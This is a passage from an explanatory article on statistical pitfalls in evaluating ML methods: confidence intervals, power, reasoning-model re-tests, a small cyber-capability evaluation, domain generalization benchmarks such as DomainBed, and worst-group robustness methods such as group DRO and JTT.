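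For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of accuracies considered plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. Of the methods they tried for comparisons and grouped questions on small tests, only the Bayesian ones had about the right coverage, apart from some that were too cautious. The Bayesian methods had a slight advantage in the simulations, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution used as the prior. With other distributions, Bayesian coverage got worse but was generally still at least as good as the normal method's.

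The two papers mostly agree about large benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but warn against it in their title for those with fewer than a few hundred. They decline to name an exact cutoff, and argue that the alternatives are easy enough to use on benchmarks of any size.

### The smallest gain a test can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed for a paired comparison:

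n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success, and W and K are defined as before for each model. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Suppose again that each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12, and detecting a gain of three points takes about 730 questions if answer sampling adds no noise. Miller gets 969 because his example uses 1/9 for ω², although his assumptions give 1/12. With one sampled answer per question from each model, the number needed rises from about 730 to about 3,600.

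On a 30-question test, the same assumptions give these detectable gains:

| Answers per question from each model | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points |
| 10 | 17.5 points |
| Unlimited | 14.8 points |

These figures are rough because the normal approximation is less accurate for such a small test. A model and its retrained version may also agree more closely than assumed in the example, which would make smaller gains detectable.

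Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With ten answers per question, the standard error of the difference in this example is 6.2 points, so only leads above 12.2 points are significant. If the true gain were five points, the measured gain would exceed that threshold about 12% of the time, and it would then be more than twice the true gain.

### Re-testing gains in mathematical reasoning

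Hochlehnert and colleagues wanted to know how much of the reported progress in language-model reasoning could come from evaluation settings and chance. They first changed one setting at a time on models that were already trained. Besides the temperature effect described earlier, they found these differences:

- **Evaluation seed:** They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. In their final results for the 2024 AIME, the largest is 8.9.
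- **Top-p:** This setting restricts the model to its most likely next words. Changing it moved average accuracy by up to 8 points.
- **Hardware:** The same model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. For a larger model the figure was 6 points.
- **Evaluation software:** Switching between two programs usually changed scores by one or two points, but one model fell from 22.2% to 17.7%.
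- **Output limit and prompt:** Cutting answers short lowered accuracy, as did leaving out the chat format that a model had learned to expect.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The team usually averaged ten runs for the AIME. If it did so for the hardware scores, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by more than four points, which is about half of the larger hardware effect and most of the smaller one. The software comparison averaged only three runs, and its 4.5-point drop is less than twice the standard error implied by that model's usual variation.

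The re-test of published models described earlier used ten evaluation runs on small tests and three on larger ones. The table below shows how much selected models improved on their starting models. The supervised models learned from worked solutions that larger models had written.

| Trained model | Training | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
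| FastCuRL | Reinforcement | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
| s1.1 | Supervised | +6.7 | +13.7 | +3.7 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |
| OpenThinker2 | Supervised | +40.7 | +33.7 | +4.5 |

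Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave modest gains and often overfitted to older tests, while supervised fine-tuning gave larger gains that carried over to new ones. LIMR and Oat-Zero fit this description, since their gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete some 2024 problems from memory but none from 2025. Their gains may therefore reflect contamination in the starting model as well as overfitting during reinforcement learning.

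DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero are clear exceptions. The team says Open Reasoner Zero beat the makers' instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, but in their results it scored lower on one of the six, a science and mathematics test called Minerva (31.6% against 34.9%).

The paper's verdict on the weaker reinforcement-learning models may be too harsh. One of its figures shows their gains within the range of the starting model's single-run scores. That range shows how misleading one run can be, but it is too strict a standard for averages of ten runs. FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on the 2025 AIME has a standard error of about 2.0 from answer sampling, yet the paper says its gains did not carry over significantly. The gain could still fail to appear on other questions or in a second training run, since the standard error covers neither. DeepScaleR's advantage is more convincing because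 it appeared in both years of the AIME and on a much larger test.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method. The fine-tuned models were trained on larger models' reasoning, while most of the reinforcement-learning models did not have this help during the training being tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues also list Eurus2 Prime under supervised fine-tuning, although the paper they cite for it is about reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning gains of 18 points and more are far too large to be noise, but part of the improvement comes from the larger models' reasoning.

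*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites the criticism in proposing an alternative to reinforcement learning, and Tu and colleagues cite it in recommending that researchers plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both models. Both papers rely on the original measurements for this point, so neither independently confirms it.

Researchers also disagree about what the remaining gains mean. In Hochlehnert's results, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per question, but by only 0.2 points when a question counted as solved if any of ten attempts was correct. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports a stronger version of this pattern. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts, but when any correct attempt counted, the trained models lost more questions than they gained. *Reinforcement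 Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) had already argued that counting any correct final answer can miss improvements in the reasoning behind it. It also cites a study that found significant gains with up to 1,024 attempts.

Chance also affects the number of lost questions. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, so the question can look lost even though the model's ability hasn't changed. Lost and gained questions are counted in the two cells of the paired table where the models differ, and McNemar's test can check whether the imbalance between those counts is larger than expected by chance.

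### Three runs in ten against six in ten

Safety evaluations can involve long, expensive tasks that evaluators repeat only a few times. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute described tests of an Anthropic language model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model finished a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later, the institute reported that a newer version had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 runs, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

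The success rate doubled from 3 of 10 runs to 6 of 10, but the exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later one. Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, but Fisher's exact test compares the rates directly. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, the earlier version would get three or fewer with a probability of 18.5%. Including equally large differences in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.37. With three successes for the earlier version, the later one would have needed at least nine to bring the p-value below 0.05.

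A p-value of 0.37 is not evidence that the versions are equally capable. Fisher's test is conservative with so few runs, and a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives about a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher success rate. The newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had finished that simulation before. An evaluator might reasonably strengthen safeguards based on this evidence, but it is not enough to claim that the success rate doubled.

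If the true rates were 30% and 60%, about 40 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would all use one simulated network, so they wouldn't show how either version performs on others. The Decoder notes that the simulations had no active defenders or security monitoring, so extra runs wouldn't show how either version performs against them.

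## Choosing a model when the test data come from a new domain

A developer has to choose a model's settings without data from the hospital that will use it, so the choice depends on an assumption about how the new hospital resembles the old ones. Nobody can test that assumption in advance. More runs and more test items make a score more precise, but they don't help a researcher choose a model for data unlike any already collected. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters for a new domain is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the network.

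### Three selection rules

Earlier papers had used several selection rules, often without distinguishing them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defined three and ran the same experiments with each.

Pooled training-domain validation chooses the model that performs best on validation data from all the training domains combined. ERM scores 85.7% on PACS with this method. The method needs no extra networks, but it assumes that the new domain is similar enough to the training domains for the same model to be best on both.

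Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task more closely. On PACS with sketches as the test domain, the researcher trains a network on paintings and cartoons and scores it on photographs, then repeats the process holding out paintings and then cartoons. The researcher then trains a final network on all three styles, using the setting with the best average score. This rule assumes that the training and test domains come from one larger population of domains. It takes a lot of computation, since comparing 20 settings requires training 60 networks plus the final one. Each trial network also learns from only two styles, so the best setting for those networks may not be the best for the final network, which learns from three.

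Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain. To limit this advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked each algorithm against the test domain's validation data only 20 times, once for each hyperparameter setting, and used only the last checkpoint of each run. They consider oracle selection useful for studying an algorithm that has no selection rule yet, but not valid for benchmarking. Because of the limits, an oracle score can be lower than a score from pooled validation. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, ERM scored 67.1% with oracle selection and 67.5% with pooled validation.

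### ERM against eight algorithms

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their DomainBed testbed to compare ERM with eight specialized algorithms on seven image datasets. Some, such as CORAL and MMD, train the network to produce internal features with similar distributions in every training domain. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains. Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain.

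Each algorithm went through the same procedure as ERM on PACS, with 20 random settings per test domain and three repeats. This required training 45,900 networks. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets, from the first version of the paper (July 2020).

| Selection rule | ERM | Best specialized algorithm | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 66.0% |
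| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 69.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. With pooled validation, CORAL beat ERM by 0.2 points, which is about one standard error if the errors on the seven datasets are independent. The best of eight algorithms would also lead by about that much by chance if all eight were exactly as good as ERM.

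Averages over seven datasets can hide real differences on one of them. On Office-Home, Mixup scored 69.0% (standard error 0.1) and ERM 67.5% (standard error 0.5). On DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, Group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. A researcher who knew that a new problem resembled Office-Home might reasonably try Mixup. But with eight algorithms and seven datasets, some algorithms would beat ERM on some datasets by chance.

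Most of the effect of the selection rule comes from two datasets. Choosing ERM's settings with the oracle instead of pooled validation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on Colored MNIST (artificially coloured digits) and by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita (photographs of wild animals from four camera locations). On the other five datasets, accuracy changed by 1.4 points or less. Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the drop under leave-one-domain-out validation, which reduced ERM's accuracy on that dataset from 52.0% to 34.2%.

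### The Colored MNIST case

Colored MNIST shows how the selection rule can create or remove a large gain. The task is to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. A network that uses only the digit's shape can therefore reach about 75% accuracy. Each digit also has one of two colours, which usually matches the label in two of the domains and usually contradicts it in the third. The domains are named 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 after the share of digits whose colour contradicts the label.

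Suppose the hidden domain is 0.9, where colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time. In the two training domains, colour is right 90% and 80% of the time, so a network that follows colour scores about 85% on pooled validation data. A network that follows shape scores 75%, so the researcher rejects it. On the hidden domain, the shape network would still score 75%, compared with 10% for the colour network.

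| Hidden domain | ERM, pooled | IRM, pooled | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 0.9 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With pooled validation, ERM and IRM tie at about 52%. With the oracle, IRM leads by 11.7 points, nearly all of it from the 0.9 domain. At least one of IRM's 20 settings must have produced a network that relied mainly on shape. Pooled validation couldn't select it because networks that relied on colour had higher validation scores.

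The gain would look larger still if a paper compared IRM with oracle selection to ERM with pooled validation. The scores would be 70.2% and 52.0%, a difference of 18.2 points, of which 6.5 come from giving IRM the better selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against such comparisons and ask researchers to label oracle results clearly.

Leave-one-domain-out validation fails here for a different reason. If the hidden domain is 0.1, the researcher trains on 0.2 and validates on 0.9, then trains on 0.9 and validates on 0.2. Colour predicts opposite labels in these two domains, so a network that learned to predict labels from colour scores only 10% or 20%, while one that learned nothing scores 50%. The rule therefore favours settings that prevent learning, which probably explains why most of the scores in the first two rows are close to 50%.

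Oracle selection can also favor a model that failed to learn. With the oracle, MMD scored 50.2% on the 0.9 domain, which is about chance, while ERM scored 30.0%. MMD's first place in the overall oracle ranking depends on that result. Over the other six datasets, MMD averaged 0.3 points less than ERM, and IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM.

The IRM result shows that the algorithm can find a useful network where ERM rarely does, so a better selection rule could make IRM worth using on problems of this kind. Until someone finds such a rule, a user with no labelled data from the new domain gets no benefit from IRM. A user with labelled data could also train on them, so a fair comparison would include a model trained that way.

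### What the tie does not show

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM networks beat the best published average on all four datasets for which they list earlier results. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four older collections, ERM averaged 77.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best earlier result. The comparisons were unequal because ERM had more training data on one dataset, in addition to the larger network, careful tuning and stronger augmentation already mentioned. The team says its result doesn't refute the earlier work, since the older algorithms might gain from the same improvements.

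The comparison inside DomainBed was equal in these respects, and the specialized algorithms tied with ERM. That supports the narrower conclusion that none of the eight algorithms gave a clear average improvement on these datasets, with this network and 20 trials. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that none of them can ever beat ERM. Specialized algorithms usually add hyperparameters, so 20 trials cover their search spaces less thoroughly. Strong augmentation may also have removed some of the differences between domains that the algorithms were designed to handle.

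They also questioned the datasets. Anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label some cartoons for training, so success on PACS may be weak evidence that a method will work in hospitals or self-driving cars.

The paper's 2021 conference version reached a similar conclusion. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, quote it as finding that no algorithm in DomainBed beats ERM by more than 1%.

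### Larger gains with sound, video and vibration

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets. They trained 7,402 networks and used pooled training-domain validation throughout. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, then averaged the results of the chosen setting over three seeds.

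They conclude that the specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Their own results are more varied than that.

| Task | Inputs | ERM | Best specialized method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of speakers | Video, sound, text | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 1.0 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | Video, sound | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 2.0 |
| Actions in kitchens | Video, sound | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 5.1 |
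| Faults in electric motors | Vibration, sound | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 8.3 |

On the kitchen data, the best method also beat ERM with three other combinations of video, sound and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves), by 4.3 to 5.6 points. On the motor data, where each domain is a different rotation speed, MOOSA beat ERM at all four hidden speeds, by 6.8 to 9.1 points.

Dong and colleagues justify the word "marginal" by the variation between seeds, which they report for the second task in the table. The lead on that task is 2.0 points, and the standard deviations are 1.3 and 1.6. It is fairer to compare the lead with the standard error of the difference, about 1.2 points, but the lead is still too small to be convincing. If seeds varied about as much on kitchens and motors, leads of five and eight points would be far too large to be noise.

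The kitchen gain may depend on the network. Dong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Transformer networks for video and sound, testing ERM and four of the specialized methods. MBCD was still the best on kitchens, but its lead fell from 5.1 points to 0.7, with a standard error of about one point. ERM's accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 56.0%, so the lead did not shrink simply because the Transformers made the task easier. MOOSA had beaten ERM on every task with the original networks but did worse than ERM on both tasks in the repeat. The repeat did not include the motor experiment, which used a small convolutional network, so it did not test whether the 8.3-point gain there also depends on the network.

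Unequal tuning is another possible explanation. The published search ranges cover hyperparameters for each of the eight specialized methods but none for ERM, so the specialized methods apparently had 11 chances to find a good setting and ERM had one. Dong and colleagues argue that limited tuning handicaps all the methods equally, but that is true only if ERM's fixed settings, such as its learning rate, were as close to its best settings as the other methods' were to theirs. Tuning ERM's learning rate on the motor data would take little compute and would show how much of the eight points remains.

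A gain on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. On videos of actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, the method SimMMDG beat ERM by 1.9 points when the video was clean, but scored 2.2 points less than ERM when the researchers blurred it.

Dong and colleagues compared the gains from new methods with those from more varied training data. On the kitchen data, training ERM on two kitchens instead of one added 8.5 points, while switching to the best method added 5.1. On the motor data, training on three speeds instead of one added 27.3 points. More domains generally bring more examples, so the gains from adding domains combine the effects of variety and quantity. They still suggest that someone with a fixed budget should consider collecting data from another domain before trying a new algorithm.

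The strongest baseline on the human, animal and cartoon task was a large version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. With no training on the task, it scored 91.1%, about 20 points more than the best specialized method. Its training data probably included many cartoons and animals, so these were hardly new domains for CLIP. On kitchens, it scored only 33.0%, far below ERM.

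### A stronger version of ERM

Researchers have also improved ERM itself. ERM++ keeps the same objective, the average training error, but warms up the final classifier first, controls the fine-tuning more carefully, and averages the network's weights over the course of training. Zhu and colleagues quote its developers as reporting that it outperforms earlier ERM baselines and all recent leading methods on DomainBed. If that is right, a method that once beat plain ERM by a point or two may no longer beat the best simple baseline.

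Napoli and Borin (2026) provide separate evidence on ERM++ in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*. They trained networks to recognize activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs from three seconds of phone motion-sensor data. In one set of tests, the hidden domain was a dataset that other researchers had collected, and in the other it was a new phone position, such as the upper arm or the shin. They ran more than 410,000 experiments, covering 13 training objectives, including ERM and ERM++, on four networks, combined with different starting weights and changes to the networks.

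Averaged over the four networks, no objective significantly beat plain ERM in either set of tests. On hidden datasets, ERM++ had the largest gain, 0.8 points, and several other objectives were significantly worse than ERM. Most of the specialized objectives had extra hyperparameters to tune, so too small a search probably doesn't explain why they failed to beat ERM.

Combining methods worked better than using one alone. DDG, a change that lets a network adjust its filters to each input, added 1.4 points on hidden datasets by itself and 2.9 points with ERM++, for an accuracy of 70.5%. For new phone positions, the best combination was ERM++, DDG and a form of pretraining without labels. It reached 52.5%, 4.9 points more than plain ERM.

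These two figures probably overstate the benefit. Napoli and Borin used only training domains to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints, but they ranked the 260 combinations by accuracy on the hidden domains, and the best of 260 usually ranks first partly by luck. All ten of the best combinations for hidden datasets included DDG, and five included ERM++, a pattern that luck is less likely to produce.

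Most of the gain from combining ERM++ with DDG also came from one network. The weakest of the four networks improved by 9.5 points on hidden datasets, from 63.0% to 72.5%. Two others gained 1.1 and 2.5 points, and the reported average implies that the fourth lost about 1.5 points. Without the weakest network, the average gain would be less than one point. A reader who already uses one of the stronger networks would therefore probably gain little.

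Napoli and Borin also measured how much accuracy was lost through the choice of checkpoint. They scored each run every 100 steps and compared the checkpoint chosen on training domains with the oracle checkpoint, the one that did best on the hidden domain. For the ten best combinations of all three kinds of change, the average gain over plain ERM on hidden datasets was 2.3 points with the checkpoint chosen on training domains and 4.3 with the oracle. For new phone positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points. Choosing on training domains therefore achieved 53% of the oracle gain on hidden datasets and 26% on new phone positions.

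They call model selection a major bottleneck, and the Colored MNIST case supports that view. But their oracle was more permissive than DomainBed's. It chose among 100 checkpoints using the same hidden data on which they were scored, so part of the 7.6 points is luck that would disappear on new recordings. Choosing checkpoints on some people's hidden recordings and scoring them on other people's would better estimate how much a perfect selection rule could add.

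### When information about the domain must help

ERM may be hard to beat on the usual image datasets because one classifier can work for all their domains. A picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photograph, a painting or a sketch, so a classifier can give the right answer without information about the style. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with posterior drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes with the domain. For example, two groups of people may disagree about whether a sentence is offensive.

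Pooled ERM and domain-informed ERM are two ways of using data from several domains. Pooled ERM predicts the label from the input x alone. Domain-informed ERM also uses m, information about the domain such as a reader's age or a description of the image style. m must be available for the new domain too. Let R_pool be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve from x alone, and R_DI the lowest from x and m together. R_DI can't be higher than R_pool, because a classifier can ignore m.

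Their first theorem puts limits on the difference. Let γ be the margin, meaning the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given x and m. Then

E[γ · 1(the two best classifiers disagree)] ≤ R_pool − R_DI ≤ P(the two best classifiers disagree),

where 1(…) equals 1 when the classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. Domain information therefore helps most when it often changes the best answer and leaves little doubt about the new one.

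Suppose two equally common groups of readers judge the phrase "that's sick", and 90% of the younger group but only 20% of the older group call it positive. Overall, 55% of the labels are positive, so a classifier that isn't given the reader's group should always predict "positive", and it is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that is given the group predicts "positive" for younger readers and "negative" for older ones. It is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, or 15% on average, so the group information reduces the error by 30 percentage points. The theorem's lower limit is also 30 points, because the classifiers disagree only for the older half of the readers, where the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and half of 0.6 is 0.3. For a clear photograph of a dog, the difference in error would be zero because both classifiers would make the same prediction in every domain.

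Colored MNIST has posterior drift, since the same red digit probably has one label in domain 0.1 and the other in domain 0.9. If the three domains are equally common, the best classifier that doesn't know the domain relies on shape and is right 75% of the time. A classifier that knows the domain can follow colour in the first two domains and reverse it in the third. Its accuracies are then 90%, 80% and 90%, an average of 86.7%, which is higher than any method reached in DomainBed even with the oracle.

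Zhu and colleagues point out that a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new domain can serve as the domain information m. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour that usually goes with small digits in domain 0.1 usually goes with large digits in domain 0.9. A program could detect this reversal from the unlabelled images and learn which colour goes with which digits.

The theorem concerns the best possible classifiers, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will achieve the improvement. A network has to learn how the right answer changes with m, and three or four training domains provide very few examples of this. The theorem is more useful for deciding what kind of method to try. If the right answers are the same in every domain, domain information can't lower the best possible error, and a well-tuned ERM model is a sensible first choice. If they differ, a method that doesn't identify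 the domain has a limit on its accuracy that tuning can't remove.

### Gains beyond higher ordinary accuracy

Part of a method's gain on a new domain may come from higher accuracy everywhere. Effective robustness, the measure by Taori and colleagues introduced at the start, excludes that part. It counts only how far the method's accuracy on the new domain exceeds the accuracy expected of ordinary models that do equally well on the original domain.

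For example, suppose ordinary models follow the line

new-domain accuracy = 0.8 × familiar accuracy − 5.

The line for ordinary models predicts that a baseline with 90% accuracy on familiar data will get 67% on the new domain, and that a model with 92.5% will get 69%. If a new method with 92.5% accuracy on familiar data gets 70% on the new domain, it beats the baseline by three points there. An ordinary model with the same accuracy on familiar data would have gained two of those points, so only one is effective robustness.

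The other two points are still useful to someone who needs a more accurate model, but a paper that credits all three to a special technique for new domains claims too much.

The raw and effective gains can also have opposite signs, as they did for the attack-resistant models described at the start. On the same line, a method that scores 80% on familiar data is predicted to score 59% on the new domain. If it scores 62%, its effective gain is three points, but its raw gain is minus five because the baseline scores 67% there. A paper should therefore report both.

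The line also helps to explain when pooled validation works. Pooled validation chooses the model with the best score on familiar domains. If every model lies close to the line, that model also does well on the new domain. Pooled validation fails when some models lie far above or below the line. In the Colored MNIST example with 0.9 hidden, the shape network has much higher effective robustness than the colour network, but pooled validation rejects it because it is less accurate on the familiar domains.

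A researcher with too few models to fit a line can compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the training domains, for instance by stopping the more accurate one earlier in training. If the gain on the new domain disappears, it probably came from higher general accuracy. Pooled validation already measures accuracy on the training domains, so reporting it requires no extra experiments. The DomainBed results tables list accuracy only on the held-out domains, so readers can't use them to tell whether a gain came from robustness or general accuracy.

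## Choosing a model for the worst-off group

A developer who worries about accuracy on a small group, rather than at a new hospital, usually has some examples from that group already and can use them to train the model, to choose among trained models, or both. Published gains in worst-group accuracy depend heavily on how such examples were used.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but a model can classify most training images correctly from the background alone.

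| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every bird in the two small groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A cue like this, which predicts the label in most of the data but not for the right reason, is called a spurious correlation.

In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the misleading cue is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces, or 0.85%. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reported that an ERM model scored 95.6% on average and 47.2% on blond men.

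### How the main methods work

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains for the worst group directly. Instead of the overall average loss, it minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses. The program gives every group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average loss in each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a hyperparameter, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
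3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, the worse group's weight rises from 50% to 73% in ten rounds. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive to collect.

Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids that cost. The researcher trains an ERM model for a short time, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model on data in which each listed example appears many times. The method relies on the first model learning the easy cue, so that its mistakes are mostly examples where that cue points to the wrong label. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the list.

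Liu and colleagues also replaced each listed image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT's benefit therefore seems to come from changing the balance of the groups, which simpler methods can do directly. Reweighting draws examples from small groups more often, so each group appears equally often in training. Subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Both methods can balance the classes instead of the groups, which requires only the ordinary labels.

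### Re-testing against simple balancing

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the misleading cue. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the misleading cue. The team tried 50 random settings for each method on each dataset, ran each setting five times, and chose both the setting and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

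| Method | Group labels in training? | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighted classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampled classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
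| Subsampled groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling groups came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, and reweighting classes beat JTT by 2.1. Each difference depends mainly on one dataset. Group DRO led subsampling by 9.1 points on MultiNLI, and without that dataset subsampling would be ahead by 0.9. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing does badly there because few sentences contain negation words, so removing the cue gains little and discards most of the training data. JTT's deficit comes almost entirely from CelebA, where its five runs had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. A significance test showed no difference among the methods without group labels, apart from the poor result for subsampled classes on CivilComments. It is safer to conclude that class reweighting ties with JTT and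 is simpler.

JTT's average gain over ERM was 0.6 points in this re-test, compared with 16.2 in the original paper. The gain shrank mostly because ERM's average rose from 61.3% to 73.5%. JTT's average also fell, from 77.4% to 74.1%.

It is unclear why the original ERM scores were so low. Liu and colleagues say they tuned every method for worst-group accuracy, but *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists the same ERM scores as results obtained without group labels. It also cites an ERM model selected with group labels, which reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, close to the re-test's figures.

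### Later evidence from SubpopBench

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health data. They found that the algorithms helped with some kinds of shift and not others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, reprint many scores from this benchmark, SubpopBench, and some algorithms' scores differ greatly between datasets. MMD, one of the feature-matching algorithms from DomainBed, beat ERM by 14.8 points on Waterbirds and lost to it by 38.2 on CelebA.

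These scores provide a third measurement of the methods in the earlier dispute.

| Method and dataset | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | SubpopBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Waterbirds | 72.6% | 85.5% | 69.1% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 85.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 91.4% | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| ERM, CelebA | 47.2% | 79.7% | 62.6% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
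| Group DRO, CelebA | 88.9% | 86.9% | 89.0% |

Group DRO beat ERM on both datasets in all three sources, so its advantage is real, but its gain on Waterbirds ranged from 1.6 to 18.8 points. JTT's results on CelebA ranged from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 33.9.

The stopping point may explain some of this spread. A large network can eventually fit every training example, and once all the losses are near zero, the group weights have little effect. In the re-test, the best group DRO setting on Waterbirds peaked after about six of 360 passes through the data. Without early stopping or strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), group DRO lost 10.3 points on average and group reweighting lost 12, while subsampling lost only 1.5.

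A new method's lead can therefore depend on which version of the baseline it is compared with. Park and colleagues proposed SCER, which adds a penalty to group DRO to discourage the network from using features such as the background. On Waterbirds, SCER scored 91.2%, 12.6 points more than SubpopBench's group DRO. Compared with a version of group DRO that used early stopping, its lead was 1.0 point (91.7% to 90.7%). On MultiNLI, SCER beat the early-stopped version by 4.4 points (77.9% to 73.5%), but Idrissi and colleagues had already got 78.0% with group DRO.

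### Group labels in model selection

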